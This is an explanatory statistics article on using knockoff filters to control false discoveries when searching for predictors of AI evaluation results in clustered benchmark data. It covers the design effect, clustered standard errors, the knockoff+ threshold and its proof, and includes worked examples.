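# Knockoff filters for finding spurious predictors in AI evaluation data with clustered items

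## What makes a predictor of evaluation results spurious, and what are clustered items?

The knockoff filter is a statistical method for selecting the predictors that carry information about an outcome from a long list of candidates. It compares each predictor with an artificial copy that serves as a negative control, and it limits the expected share of false selections among those it makes. The usual form of the method treats the rows of the data as independent. AI evaluation data often violate this assumption because items come in groups, such as ten questions on one reading passage or fifty answers to one prompt. No published study appears to have run the filter on benchmark items grouped like this, so working out how it would behave requires combining the statistical literature with the practice of AI evaluation.

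### Evaluation results as a table

A tester evaluates a language model by sending it a set of inputs, called prompts, and scoring its outputs. Each scored output is a sample and fills one row of a table. One column holds the outcome, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the other columns hold candidate predictors. Prompt length is a prompt-level predictor because it has the same value in every row from the same prompt. Sampling temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of the model's output, is a sample-level predictor if the tester draws a new value for each sample.

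Analysts search such tables to learn what made the failed tasks hard, which a headline score doesn't show. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) tries to predict success on 45,769 tasks from 54 features of the task. In each task, an AI agent had to repair a reported fault in a software project, with 4.8 attempts per task on average. Given one task that the agent solved at least once and one that it never solved, the best model ranked the two correctly 86% of the time. Nearly all of its predictive power came from features of the reference solution and the code repository. The 27 measures of how the issue was worded reached only 60% by themselves, compared with 50% for guessing. A benchmark builder could use such a result to check whether a test consists mostly of small repairs in tidy repositories.

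Another reason to predict evaluation results is to avoid the cost of running agents. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) tried to rank 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks by difficulty before any agent had attempted them. The rank correlation between predicted and observed difficulty was 0.399 when the predictor had access to other tasks from the same benchmark and 0.225 when it did not. Both correlations are modest, but the errors are also useful, because a task that is far easier than predicted may have leaked into the training data, and one that is far harder may be impossible.

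Many benchmark papers include simpler analyses of the same kind. For a set of Dutch word puzzles, *The Shared Word* (2026) correlated features of each puzzle with average model accuracy. The frequency of the answer word had the strongest correlation (0.45), while clue length had almost none. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) regressed one model's correctness on four features of multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance. Each extra arithmetic or comparison operation cut the odds of a correct answer by 47%. Surprisingly, extra logical clauses raised the odds, and De Silva and colleagues suggest that longer conditions give the model more structure to use.

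### Accidents and unintended signals

A result as unexpected as that one invites the suspicion that it is spurious, and the word covers two different complaints.

One way a predictor can be spurious is that its association with evaluation results is an accident of the sample. Among a few hundred prompts, those that contain a semicolon may happen to be harder than the rest, but the difference disappears in the next few hundred. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of air pollution and the phase of the moon, which are correlated in one batch of measurements but not in a new one.

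A predictor can also be called spurious when its association with the result is real but comes from something the test was never meant to measure. Bell and Wang describe a classifier that was supposed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but instead detected a metal token that technicians place on the patient, which appears in the corner of the image. The token predicted disease because technicians at different hospitals placed it differently. The same problem can arise in evaluation data. Al-Haque and Johnson warn that their agent's underlying model was trained on public code, so it may solve tasks from familiar repositories more often for reasons unrelated to the structure of the task. Any feature associated with familiarity would then reliably predict success.

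Researchers use "spurious" more loosely than this split suggests. Statisticians call an association spurious when it is not causal, and *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of machine-learning work, describes such associations similarly, as "coincidental or confounded by an external variable". Bell and Wang found few machine-learning papers that relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers instead judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, whether it carried over to new data, whether a human would use it, or whether it did harm. Relevance matters most for an evaluation, because a test is meant to measure something specific.

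An accidental association fades as the sample grows, whereas a real but unintended one becomes easier to detect. The added data has to come from new prompts, because more answers to the same prompts will not expose a coincidence in how those prompts were chosen. The knockoff filter guards against accidental associations, but other tests are needed to determine whether a real association is a shortcut.

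### Null predictors and the false discovery rate

A predictor is null if it carries no information about the outcome once the other predictors are known. This means that when all the other predictors are held fixed, the distribution of the outcome is the same whatever value the null predictor takes.

Whether a predictor is null depends on which other columns are in the table. Bell and Wang point out that tidal range and the brightness of the night go together because both follow the phase of the moon. In a table that uses moon phase and tidal range to predict brightness, tidal range is null because it adds no information beyond moon phase. Without the moon column, tidal range is no longer null, although nothing about the tides has changed. A predictor can therefore be non-null merely because the real source of its association with the outcome was never recorded.

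When a table has many predictors, some are likely to pass a significance test by chance. A test at the 5% level flags a null predictor one time in twenty, so if 60 null predictors are tested, three will pass on average. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. This multiple-testing problem also affects comparisons of models. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. In 19% of the runs, the tests found a significant difference in at least one pair. Among six real models on 1,497 shared questions, five of the fifteen pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple testing, and only three did after it.

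The corrections in that study limit the chance of making even one false claim. With 60 predictors, the simplest correction, Bonferroni's, selects a predictor only if its p-value is below 0.05/60, or about 0.0008. That is too strict for an exploratory screen, where a couple of false leads do little damage. A less strict approach is to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of null predictors among those selected. If a procedure selects R predictors and V of them are null, the false discovery rate is the average of V/R over repeated datasets, with the ratio set to zero when the procedure selects nothing.

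Suppose ten of the 60 predictors are real and testing each predictor at the 5% level finds all ten. The 50 null predictors add 2.5 false discoveries on average, so roughly a fifth of the list is wrong. If all 60 are null, every selected predictor is a false discovery, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of selecting at least one. The rate is an average over many datasets, so a procedure with a rate of 10% can still produce a list that is half wrong on a particular dataset.

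### Where clusters come from

These calculations assume that the analyst knows how much information the rows contain. A cluster is a group of rows that share a source and so tend to have similar results. Clusters arise in evaluation data in several ways.

Reading-comprehension benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get most of them wrong. Multilingual benchmarks ask the same question in many languages. Testers also run the same prompt repeatedly, because a model's output varies between runs. In Al-Haque and Johnson's data, 49.8% of the tasks succeeded on every attempt and 32.5% on none, so for about four tasks in five the second attempt had the same result as the first.

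Templates also create clusters, though less visibly. De Silva and colleagues derived 5,180 of their questions from 118 rules that engineers had written, about 44 questions per rule. Software tasks cluster by repository. The 45,769 tasks above came from 1,553 repositories, an average of about 29 each, and a feature like the number of files in the repository hardly differs among tasks from the same repository. Al-Haque and Johnson split their data into training and test sets by task, so many repositories presumably had tasks in both. A flexible model can identify a repository from its file counts and predict the usual outcome of its training tasks. That would make repository features seem more useful even if none of them mattered in itself, and the published results do not show by how much.

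Finally, many models may answer the same items. The rows for one item then share its difficulty, so twenty models failing the same hard item does not give twenty independent pieces of evidence about what makes items hard.

Counting such rows as independent is an old mistake. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, trace it to the ecologist Hurlbert, who coined the term pseudoreplication for treating repeated measurements of one experimental unit as separate units.

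### Intraclass correlation and design effect

How much a cluster's rows repeat one another is a matter of degree, and the intraclass correlation measures it. Split the variance of the outcome into a part that lies between clusters, σ_b², and a part that lies within them, σ_w². The intraclass correlation is

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

An intraclass correlation of 0 means that two samples from the same prompt are no more alike than samples from different prompts, while a value of 1 means that every sample from a prompt gets the same score.

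Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the intraclass correlation by running most of their models 64 times on each question. It ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for reasoning and tool use, and from about 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval across documents. GPT-4o had the lowest value on the hardest GAIA questions, where it was right 6.6% of the time and rarely got the same question right consistently. Al-Haque and Johnson do not report an intraclass correlation, but the mean and spread of their pass rates imply one of roughly 0.8.

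The cost of this repetition follows in two steps. Take m rows from one cluster, each with variance σ². The variance of their sum contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, and each covariance equals ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If the rows were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect, a term from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. It multiplies the variance of an average and of the estimated effect of any predictor that is constant within clusters. Dividing the number of rows by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent rows that would be equally informative.

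Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, shows how the adjustment can change a finding. Żatuchin, who works for a company that measures how brands appear in AI answers, sent four models 120 prompts, such as requests for the best estate agent in a city, five times each and recorded whether each answer named a person. The intraclass correlation was 0.258. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect is 5.90, so the 2,400 answers carry about as much information as 407 independent ones. Nine of the prompts existed both in English and in the local language. The models named a person in 36.7% of answers to the English versions and 15.6% of answers to the local ones. A test that treated the 180 answers in each group as independent would give p < 0.00001. Żatuchin's clustered test gives p = 0.074, because the gap, though large, comes from only nine pairs of prompts.

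Sampling the same prompts more times soon adds little information. As the number of samples per prompt, m, grows, the effective sample size approaches but never exceeds the number of clusters divided by the intraclass correlation, ρ. GPT-5 with web search had an intraclass correlation of 0.774 on the 53 easiest GAIA questions, so 64 runs of each question produce 3,392 rows but only as much information as about 68 independent ones. Mustahsan and colleagues give a standard error that divides by the total number of runs, as if all were independent. Their later variance formula, which separates variation between questions from variation between runs, is the one to use.

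De Silva and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.896 within rules, a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample of about 130, but these figures fit badly with others in the same paper. For right-or-wrong answers with accuracy near 75%, a correlation of 0.896 would require accuracy to vary between rules with a standard deviation of about 0.41, and the observed figure is 0.222. The observed figure suggests a correlation nearer 0.24, a design effect of about 11 and an effective sample somewhere under 500. A design effect of about 11 also agrees with their finding that confidence intervals computed rule by rule are 3.2 times as wide as the naive ones, since the square of 3.2 is about 10. The published 0.896 may instead be the reliability of a whole rule's average, which is always higher than the intraclass correlation. Either way, the 5,180 questions carry far less information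 than the same number of independent questions would. A comparison of the top two models gives p = 0.15 with questions as the unit of analysis and p = 0.51 with rules.

Ignoring clustering makes results too confident for a prompt-level predictor, but it can make evidence look weaker for a predictor that varies within clusters. In the data of Mandujano Reyes, more than one model answered each question, so the model varies within clusters. An analysis that ignored which rows shared a question found weaker evidence of differences between the models (F = 2.90) than one that compared them question by question (F = 4.45), because it treated differences in question difficulty as noise.

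### Clustered standard errors

The design effect is a planning formula and assumes clusters of equal size with one common correlation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought to model evaluation a method from the social sciences that takes the dependence straight from the data. Let s̄ be the mean score over n questions. Then

SE(clustered)² = SE(naive)² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

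where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same cluster. If two questions on one passage tend to land on the same side of the mean, their product is positive and the standard error grows. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the products cancel and the naive error comes back. If they agree perfectly, each cluster counts as a single observation.

Miller computed both errors for Anthropic models on three real benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM contains school mathematics problems in several languages. The last two columns of the table are additions to Miller's results, calculated from the ratios and the average number of questions per cluster, which is about 16 for DROP, 3 for RACE-H and 10 for MGSM.

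| Benchmark | Clustered error (points) | Naive error (points) | Ratio | Implied design effect | Implied intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 1.34 | 0.44 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 0.5 |
| RACE-H | 0.51 | 0.46 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 0.1 |
| MGSM | 1.62 | 0.86 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 0.3 |

Ignoring the passages does little harm on RACE-H, but on DROP it makes the standard error too small by a factor of three. An analyst can't tell which case applies just from knowing that a benchmark tests reading comprehension. In simulated data, Mandujano Reyes got ratios of 1.4 to 2.1, with larger ratios for larger and more tightly correlated clusters.

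Miller's formula is for an average score, but the appendix derives it as a regression with a single constant column. Replacing that column with predictors gives clustered standard errors for their coefficients. These standard errors are reliable only with enough clusters, and Didenko and colleagues cite a common minimum of about 50. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) found through simulations that, with few clusters, accurate intervals required both reducing the sample to its effective size and adjusting the degrees of freedom.

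### Nine thousand prompts from one hundred definitions

One recent dataset has nearly every feature at issue here. Motger, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features*, asked whether a prompt's grammar predicts how well a model will do with it. The task was to sort 625 software requirements into functional (what a system should do) and non-functional (how well it should do it). The prompts differed only in how they defined these two classes.

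Motger and colleagues began with 100 pairs of definitions. For each pair, they chose 30 linguistic metrics, such as the number of words or the depth of the sentence's grammatical tree. A language model then wrote three paraphrases per metric, meant to lower it, keep it level and raise it, which made 90 variants per pair and 9,000 in all. Five open models classified the requirements under every variant. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) using 124 linguistic features of the definitions explained 42% of the variance in F1, a combined measure of precision and recall. The models tended to perform worse with definitions that had many noun compounds, long words and chains of "and".

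The 90 variants of a pair come from the same original and probably resemble it. The paraphrases moved only 46% of the targeted metrics in the intended direction when the aim was to lower them, and 62% when it was to raise them. The analysis used ten-fold cross-validation, in which the forest trains on nine tenths of the data and predicts the rest, with folds balanced by metric and by target. The paper describes no step that keeps the variants of one pair in the same fold. Under an ordinary random split, for each variant in the test fold, about 80 others from the same pair would be in the training data. The forest could then score well by recognising which pair a variant came from, without learning a general rule about grammar.

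Their significance test has the same gap. It compares the forest's accuracy with its accuracy on 500 shuffled versions of the data, and they don't mention restricting the shuffle to preserve the families. They correct for multiple testing across combinations of performance measure and regression method, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is designed to control the false discovery rate. The correction does not cover the 124 features, which they rank by importance without testing them individually.

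The grammatical findings may still be real. The five models largely agreed on which features mattered, with rank correlations from 0.86 to 0.95, but all five were tested on the same 9,000 variants of the same 100 pairs, so a coincidence in those pairs would have affected them all. The long words behind the effect were mostly names of quality attributes, such as "maintainability" and "portability", which suggests that part of the signal comes from the content of certain original definitions. The paper gives no intraclass correlation. If it were 0.5, the design effect would be 45.5, and for any feature that a family shares, the 9,000 variants would provide about as much information as 198 independent ones.

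### A running example

In a smaller invented dataset, a tester writes 200 prompts and draws 10 samples from each, which gives 2,000 rows in 200 clusters. Of the 60 candidate predictors, 40 are prompt-level, such as prompt length, topic or the presence of a negation, and 20 are sample-level, such as a randomly drawn temperature or a random order of the answer options. The intraclass correlation of the outcome is 0.5, well inside the range that Mustahsan and colleagues measured.

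The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. For a prompt-level predictor, the 2,000 rows are equivalent to about 364 independent rows, and a naive standard error is too small by a factor of √5.5, or 2.3. Drawing ten more samples from every prompt would double the number of rows but raise the 364 only to about 381, and no number of samples would raise it above 400. Doubling the number of prompts instead would raise it to 727. For a temperature drawn independently for each sample, the 2,000 rows are equivalent to at least 2,000 independent rows, because high and low settings can be compared within each prompt. The effective sample size is about 364 for 40 of the predictors in the table and at least 2,000 for the other 20.

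## How does the knockoff filter work, and why does it limit false discoveries?

Suppose for now that the tester writes 2,000 unrelated prompts and draws one sample from each, so that the rows are independent. The table still has 60 candidate predictors and a column recording whether each answer was right or wrong. A regression will give some weight to almost every predictor, including the null ones, so the tester needs to know how large a weight must be to count as evidence.

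The usual approach computes a p-value for each predictor, but p-values can be unreliable in regressions with many predictors. In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) simulated logistic regression, a standard method for right-or-wrong outcomes, with 500 rows and 200 predictors. A null predictor got a p-value below 0.05 in 17% to 19% of the simulations instead of the intended 5%. The distortion should be milder in the tester's table, which has far more rows per predictor, but the tester would have no simple way to check this.

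The knockoff filter compares each predictor with an artificial copy, called a knockoff, and does not need p-values. The analyst makes the knockoffs without looking at the outcome, so they add no information about it. Any importance a knockoff appears to have comes from chance or from its correlation with other predictors. The filter selects a predictor only if it looks clearly more important than its knockoff.

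### The procedure

1. Make a knockoff of every predictor, so that the table has 120 predictor columns instead of 60.
2. Fit one model of the outcome to all 120 columns together.
3. For each original predictor, subtract the importance of its knockoff from its own importance. The difference is its W score.
4. Choose a target false discovery rate, q, and compute a threshold from the W scores.
5. Select every predictor whose W score is at or above the threshold.

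The first step, constructing the knockoffs, is the hard one. Suppose that prompts with more words are harder, and that the number of sentences makes no difference once the word count is known. The sentence count is then null, but it is correlated with the word count, so a fitted model will often give it some of the weight that belongs to the word count. The knockoff of the sentence count is a fair control only if it is equally likely to pick up that weight, so it must be just as correlated with the word count as the real sentence count is.

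Shuffling a column destroys this correlation. Barber and Candès (2015) introduced the filter in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Knockoffs*, where they also tested shuffled copies on simulated data with 300 rows and 100 predictors. Every pair of predictors had a correlation of 0.3, and 30 of the predictors affected the outcome. They applied the same shuffle to every column, so the copies kept their correlations with one another but lost those with the originals. With a target false discovery rate of 20%, the actual rate was 45.6% with shuffled copies and 12.3% with knockoffs.

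### Fixed-X knockoffs

There are two main versions of the filter, which differ in what the analyst must assume. Barber and Candès treated the predictor values as fixed numbers, so their version is now known as fixed-X. It assumes a linear model for the outcome,

y = Xβ + z,

where y is the column of n outcomes, X is the table of p predictors, β holds their coefficients and z holds independent Gaussian errors of equal variance σ². A predictor is null if its coefficient is zero.

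After scaling each column of X to length 1, the analyst computes the Gram matrix, Σ = XᵀX, which contains the inner product of every pair of columns. If the columns have mean zero, these are the correlations. The knockoff columns, X̃, must satisfy

X̃ᵀX̃ = Σ and XᵀX̃ = Σ − diag(s),

where diag(s) is a diagonal matrix with one number, s_j, for each predictor. Under these conditions the knockoffs have the same correlations with one another as the originals have, and the knockoff of sentence count has the same correlation with word count as sentence count itself. The one correlation that may differ is between a predictor and its own knockoff, which is 1 − s_j.

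A formula produces such columns directly:

X̃ = X(I − Σ⁻¹diag(s)) + ŨC.

Here Ũ is a matrix whose p columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other and to every column of X, and C is a matrix for which CᵀC = 2diag(s) − diag(s)Σ⁻¹diag(s). Such a Ũ exists only if the table has at least twice as many rows as predictors. The tester needs at least 120 rows and has 2,000.

The analyst wants each s_j to be as close to 1 as possible, because a knockoff that nearly duplicates its original will look nearly as important, even when the original is a real predictor. Correlation among the predictors limits how large s can be, since 2Σ − diag(s) must have no negative eigenvalues. The simplest choice gives every predictor the same s_j, the smaller of 1 and twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. A numerical optimiser can usually do better by choosing a separate value for each predictor.

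Matching the Gram matrix is enough under the linear model, where the inner products of the 2p columns with the outcome are Gaussian with covariance σ² times the Gram matrix of all 2p columns. Swapping a null predictor with its knockoff leaves that matrix unchanged. It also leaves the means unchanged, because the two columns have the same inner product with every predictor that affects the outcome. The importance measure must therefore depend on the data only through these inner products and the Gram matrix. This rules out tuning the model by cross-validation, as *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* (Luo, Fithian and Lei, 2022) points out.

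Right-or-wrong answers do not fit this model exactly, because their errors are not Gaussian and have a larger variance for prompts with a 50% chance of success than for prompts with a 95% chance. Some departures from the model have little effect on the false discovery rate. When Barber and Candès used heavy-tailed errors taken from measurements of HIV drug resistance, the stricter form of their filter had a rate of 20.3% against a target of 20%. That result does not cover binary outcomes, but the second version of the filter handles them without approximation.

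### Model-X knockoffs and swap exchangeability

Candès and colleagues reversed the assumptions with model-X knockoffs, which treat the predictors as random and require the analyst to know their joint distribution. But the method assumes nothing about how the outcome depends on the predictors. The relationship may be non-linear, the outcome may be binary, and there may be more predictors than rows.

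Let X now stand for the predictors in a single row and X̃ for their knockoffs. The knockoffs must meet two conditions:

- For any set S of predictors, swapping each member of S with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of (X, X̃) unchanged.
- Given X, the knockoffs are independent of the outcome, which holds automatically if the analyst makes them without using the outcome.

With three predictors and S = {2, 3}, for example, (X₁, X̃₂, X̃₃, X̃₁, X₂, X₃) must have the same distribution as (X₁, X₂, X₃, X̃₁, X̃₂, X̃₃). This is stronger than requiring correlations to match, because it covers the whole joint distribution.

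The filter's guarantee rests on a consequence of these conditions called swap exchangeability. Swapping any set of null predictors with their knockoffs throughout the table leaves the joint distribution of the whole dataset, including the outcomes, unchanged. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2019) explain in *Robust inference with knockoffs* that someone who saw all the data, with the labels of a null predictor and its knockoff removed, could do no better than chance at telling which was the original. The guess would be easier for a predictor that affects the outcome, because only the original carries extra information about the outcome.

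The analyst does not know which predictors are null, so in practice the knockoffs have to satisfy the first condition for every set of predictors.

### Drawing a knockoff row

If the predictors in a row have a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, there is an explicit recipe. Write D for diag(s). Given the observed row x, written as a column, draw the knockoff row from a Gaussian distribution with

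mean = x − DΣ⁻¹x and covariance = 2D − DΣ⁻¹D.

The original and knockoff rows together are then Gaussian with covariance

[ Σ, Σ − D ; Σ − D, Σ ],

where the semicolon separates the upper and lower blocks. Swapping any predictor with its knockoff leaves this matrix the same. A Gaussian distribution with a given mean depends only on its covariance, so the whole joint distribution is unchanged too.

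Take just two predictors, word count and sentence count, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.8. The smallest eigenvalue of Σ is 0.2, so the largest common value of s is 0.4. Working through the formula, the knockoff of word count has a mean of

−0.11 × (word count) + 0.89 × (sentence count),

and a variance of 0.36 around that mean. For a prompt with a word count of 2 and a sentence count of 1, the mean is about 0.67. The knockoff of word count thus comes mostly from the sentence count plus random noise. Across many rows it has variance 1, a correlation of 0.8 with sentence count and a correlation of 0.6 with the real word count. If the two predictors were uncorrelated, s could equal 1, and each knockoff would simply be a fresh random draw that ignored the original.

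Many features of prompts, such as whether a prompt contains a negation, are not Gaussian. Candès and colleagues give a general method that draws the knockoffs one at a time, each from the distribution of its predictor given all the other predictors and the knockoffs already drawn. The method is exact but often hard to compute, so they also suggest an approximation that matches only the means and covariances.

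The model-X assumption is more reasonable for some predictors than for others. A tester who sets the temperature with a random number generator knows its distribution exactly, and can make a valid knockoff by running the generator again. For prompt length, the tester must estimate the distribution from data. Extra prompts that no model has answered can improve this estimate, because it does not use the outcome. Errors in the estimate can raise the false discovery rate, but Barber and colleagues bound the increase.

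### W scores

The analyst next fits a model to the originals and knockoffs together. A common choice is the lasso, a regression with a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. If b_j is the fitted coefficient of predictor j and b̃_j is that of its knockoff, the W score is

W_j = |b_j| − |b̃_j|.

A real predictor tends to have a large positive score, while a null predictor is equally likely to have a positive or negative score of any given size.

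Under model-X, the importance measure can come from the lasso, logistic regression, a random forest or almost any other method, and the analyst may tune it by cross-validation on all 120 columns. The only requirement is that the method trethe originals and knockoffs alike, so that swapping a predictor with its knockoff changes the sign of its W score and leaves the other scores unchanged. An analyst who looked at the results for the originals first and then chose the model that favoured them would break this rule.

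A badly chosen importance measure does not produce extra false discoveries, but it can miss real predictors. Candès and colleagues give the example of two independent coin flips and an outcome that equals 1 when exactly one of the coins lands heads. Neither coin is correlated with the outcome, although together they determine it. A measure based on each coin's correlation with the outcome would miss both, whereas a method that captures interactions could find them.

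### The threshold

For a target rate q, the knockoff+ threshold is the smallest t at which

(1 + number of W scores at or below −t) / (number of W scores at or above t) ≤ q.

The analyst tries only values of t that equal the size of some non-zero score. If none of them satisfies the inequality, the filter selects nothing.

The denominator is the number of predictors the filter would select at cutoff t. The numerator estimates how many of them are null. Since null scores are symmetric around zero, about as many nulls should score at or below −t as at or above t. The analyst can't count the nulls at or below −t separately, so the numerator uses all scores in that range. That count includes any non-null predictors there, so the estimate tends to be too high.

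Suppose that twelve predictors have these W scores:

5.1, 4.4, 3.9, 3.2, 2.8, 2.5, −2.1, 1.9, 1.6, −1.2, 0.7, −0.4.

| Cutoff t | Scores at or above t | Scores at or below −t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9 | 3 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 2 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
| 1.2 | 8 | 2 | 3/8 = 0.38 |
| 1.6 | 8 | 1 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 1.9 | 7 | 1 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| 2.1 | 6 | 1 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| 2.5 | 6 | 0 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
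| 2.8 | 5 | 0 | 1/5 = 0.20 |

At q = 0.2, the smallest cutoff that qualifies is 2.5, and the filter selects six predictors. The cutoff of 2.8 also qualifies but would select only five. Beyond 2.8, the numerator stays at 1 while the denominator shrinks, so the ratio rises. At q = 0.1, no cutoff qualifies and the filter selects nothing, even though the six largest scores are all positive.

### Why the filter can return an empty list

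The numerator is always at least 1, so the ratio can be q or lower only if at least 1/q predictors clear the cutoff. The filter therefore selects either no predictors or at least five at q = 0.2, and either none or at least ten at q = 0.1. Luo and colleagues call this the threshold phenomenon. They simulated 200 clinical trials of five drugs each, in which ten of the 1,000 drugs worked. At q = 0.2, the filter found far more of the working drugs than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure did, but it failed at lower values of q.

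This matters for evaluation data because a tester may expect only a few real predictors. *Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values* (Fischer and Sechidis, 2025) reports simulations with three real predictors and q = 0.2, in which the filter selected nothing in 1,490 of 2,000 runs. The next most common result was a list of exactly five predictors, at least two of which must have been false discoveries.

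The original guarantee holds for a q chosen in advance, so it does not cover trying again at q = 0.2 after an empty result at 0.1. If every predictor is null, an analyst who keeps raising q until something passes will usually end up with a list made up entirely of false discoveries.

Fischer and Sechidis offer a version that lets the level depend on the data. If the ordinary threshold selects nothing, their procedure uses the smallest cutoff with no negative scores beyond it and reports the ratio at that cutoff as the level. In the example above, an analyst who began with q = 0.1 would get the same six predictors at a reported level of 1/6, or about 0.17. In the 1,490 empty runs, the procedure selected 3.27 predictors on average, at an average level of 0.313. It guarantees that the false discovery proportion divided by the reported level is at most 1 on average. This guarantee is weaker than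 a fixed limit of 10%, but the result is more useful to a tester than an empty list.

Luo and colleagues keep the ordinary guarantee and add a second test for predictors that the filter missed. Their method never selects fewer predictors than the original filter, but it takes more computation. They implement it for fixed-X knockoffs and describe how to adapt it to model-X.

### Null scores as coin flips

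If q is fixed in advance, the knockoff+ threshold guarantees a false discovery rate of at most q for any number of rows.

The proof starts from swap exchangeability, which means that swapping any set of null predictors with their knockoffs leaves the distribution of the dataset unchanged. The distribution of the W scores is therefore unchanged too. The swap reverses the signs of only the swapped predictors' scores, so the scores have the same distribution whichever null signs are reversed. The null signs must therefore behave like independent tosses of a fair coin, even when the sizes of all the scores and the signs of the non-null ones are known.

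Now let T be the threshold and R the number of predictors selected. Let V⁺ be the number of null predictors with scores at or above T, and V⁻ the number with scores at or below −T. The false discovery proportion is V⁺/R. By the definition of the threshold, 1 plus the number of scores at or below −T is no more than qR. That number includes all the negative nulls, so 1 + V⁻ ≤ qR, and therefore

V⁺/R ≤ q × V⁺/(1 + V⁻).

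The last step is to show that V⁺/(1 + V⁻) is at most 1 on average. If the cutoff were fixed in advance and N null scores were at least that large in absolute value, V⁺ and V⁻ would be the numbers of heads and tails in N fair coin tosses. With two tosses, the ratio is 2 for two heads, 1/2 for one of each and 0 for two tails, which averages to 0.75. In general, the average is 1 − 1/2ᴺ, which is below 1.

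The real cutoff depends on the data, which could spoil this result if the analyst were able to stop at a lucky moment. To see why that does not happen, imagine raising the cutoff from zero, so that the null scores drop out one at a time, smallest first. Suppose that a positive and b negative null scores remain, so the ratio is a/(1 + b). The next one to drop out is positive with probability a/(a + b), because the order depends on the sizes of the scores and the sizes say nothing about the signs. If b is at least 1, the expected value of the ratio after the drop is

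[a/(a + b)] × (a − 1)/(1 + b) + [b/(a + b)] × a/b = a/(1 + b).

The ratio is therefore the same on average after the drop as before it. If no negative scores remain, the next drop can only lower it. A process that never rises on average is called a supermartingale, and no stopping rule can raise its average if the rule uses only what has happened so far. The knockoff+ threshold is such a rule because it depends on how many positive and negative scores remain, not on which will drop out next. The average of V⁺/(1 + V⁻) at the chosen cutoff is therefore still at most 1, and the false discovery rate is at most q.

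The argument assumes nothing about the outcome or the model except the fair coins. Candès and colleagues could therefore reuse the 2015 proof for model-X knockoffs, and *Data-driven sparse identification of governing PDEs via knockoff filters and multi-criteria trade-offs* (2026) applies the same argument to choosing terms for a differential equation.

### What the plus one does

The name "knockoff+" distinguishes this threshold from a more lenient one that omits the 1 in the numerator. On the twelve scores above, the lenient threshold would be 1.6 at q = 0.2 and would select eight predictors instead of six. At q = 0.1 it would select six instead of none.

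When every predictor is null, leaving out the plus one gives a false discovery rate of at least 50%, however small q is. The ratio is then zero whenever the score with the largest absolute value is positive, so the filter selects something in at least half of all datasets. With the plus one and q = 0.2, the filter needs a run of five positive scores at the top, or a longer run with few negatives. The chance of this is about 3.4% for a long list of predictors, so the 20% guarantee is very conservative in this case. The 3.4% figure comes from a calculation based on the coin-flip property, and the calculation is not in the papers cited here.

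The lenient version does control a modified false discovery rate, which adds 1/q to the number of selected predictors in the denominator. The difference is small when the filter selects a hundred predictors, but it matters more when the filter selects only a few. In one simulation by Barber and Candès with strongly correlated predictors, where the filter typically made fewer than five discoveries, the lenient version had a false discovery rate of 26.7% against a target of 20%.

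Rajchert and Keich (2022) showed in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Competition* that, at common targets including 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, replacing the 1 with any smaller number either leaves the selected list unchanged or allows the false discovery rate to exceed q in some cases. They also note that researchers who identify proteins by mass spectrometry were using the same kind of comparison, with decoys in place of knockoffs, before the knockoff filter existed.

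### How well it finds real predictors

The guarantee is useful only if the filter also finds real predictors, since a method that selected nothing would have a false discovery rate of zero. Barber and Candès simulated data with 3,000 rows and 1,000 uncorrelated predictors, 30 of which affected the outcome, and set a target false discovery rate of 20%. Knockoff+ found 61.5% of the real predictors with a false discovery rate of 15.1%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure found 48.9% with a rate of 18.7%, but it has no general guarantee in this setting. A corrected version with a guarantee found only 19.1%.

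The filter found fewer real predictors as the correlation between predictors increased, because neighbouring columns became harder to tell apart. Researchers are still looking for ways to raise its power, according to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems.

The guarantee also applies to the list as a whole, not to each predictor on it. A predictor that barely clears the cutoff is usually more doubtful than one with a very large score. *Estimating the local false discovery rate under an unknown symmetric null* (2026) points out that an individual selection's probability of being false can be much higher than q, even when the false discovery rate is at most q. In the worked example, the tester should be more confident in the predictor that scored 5.1 than in the one that scored 2.5.

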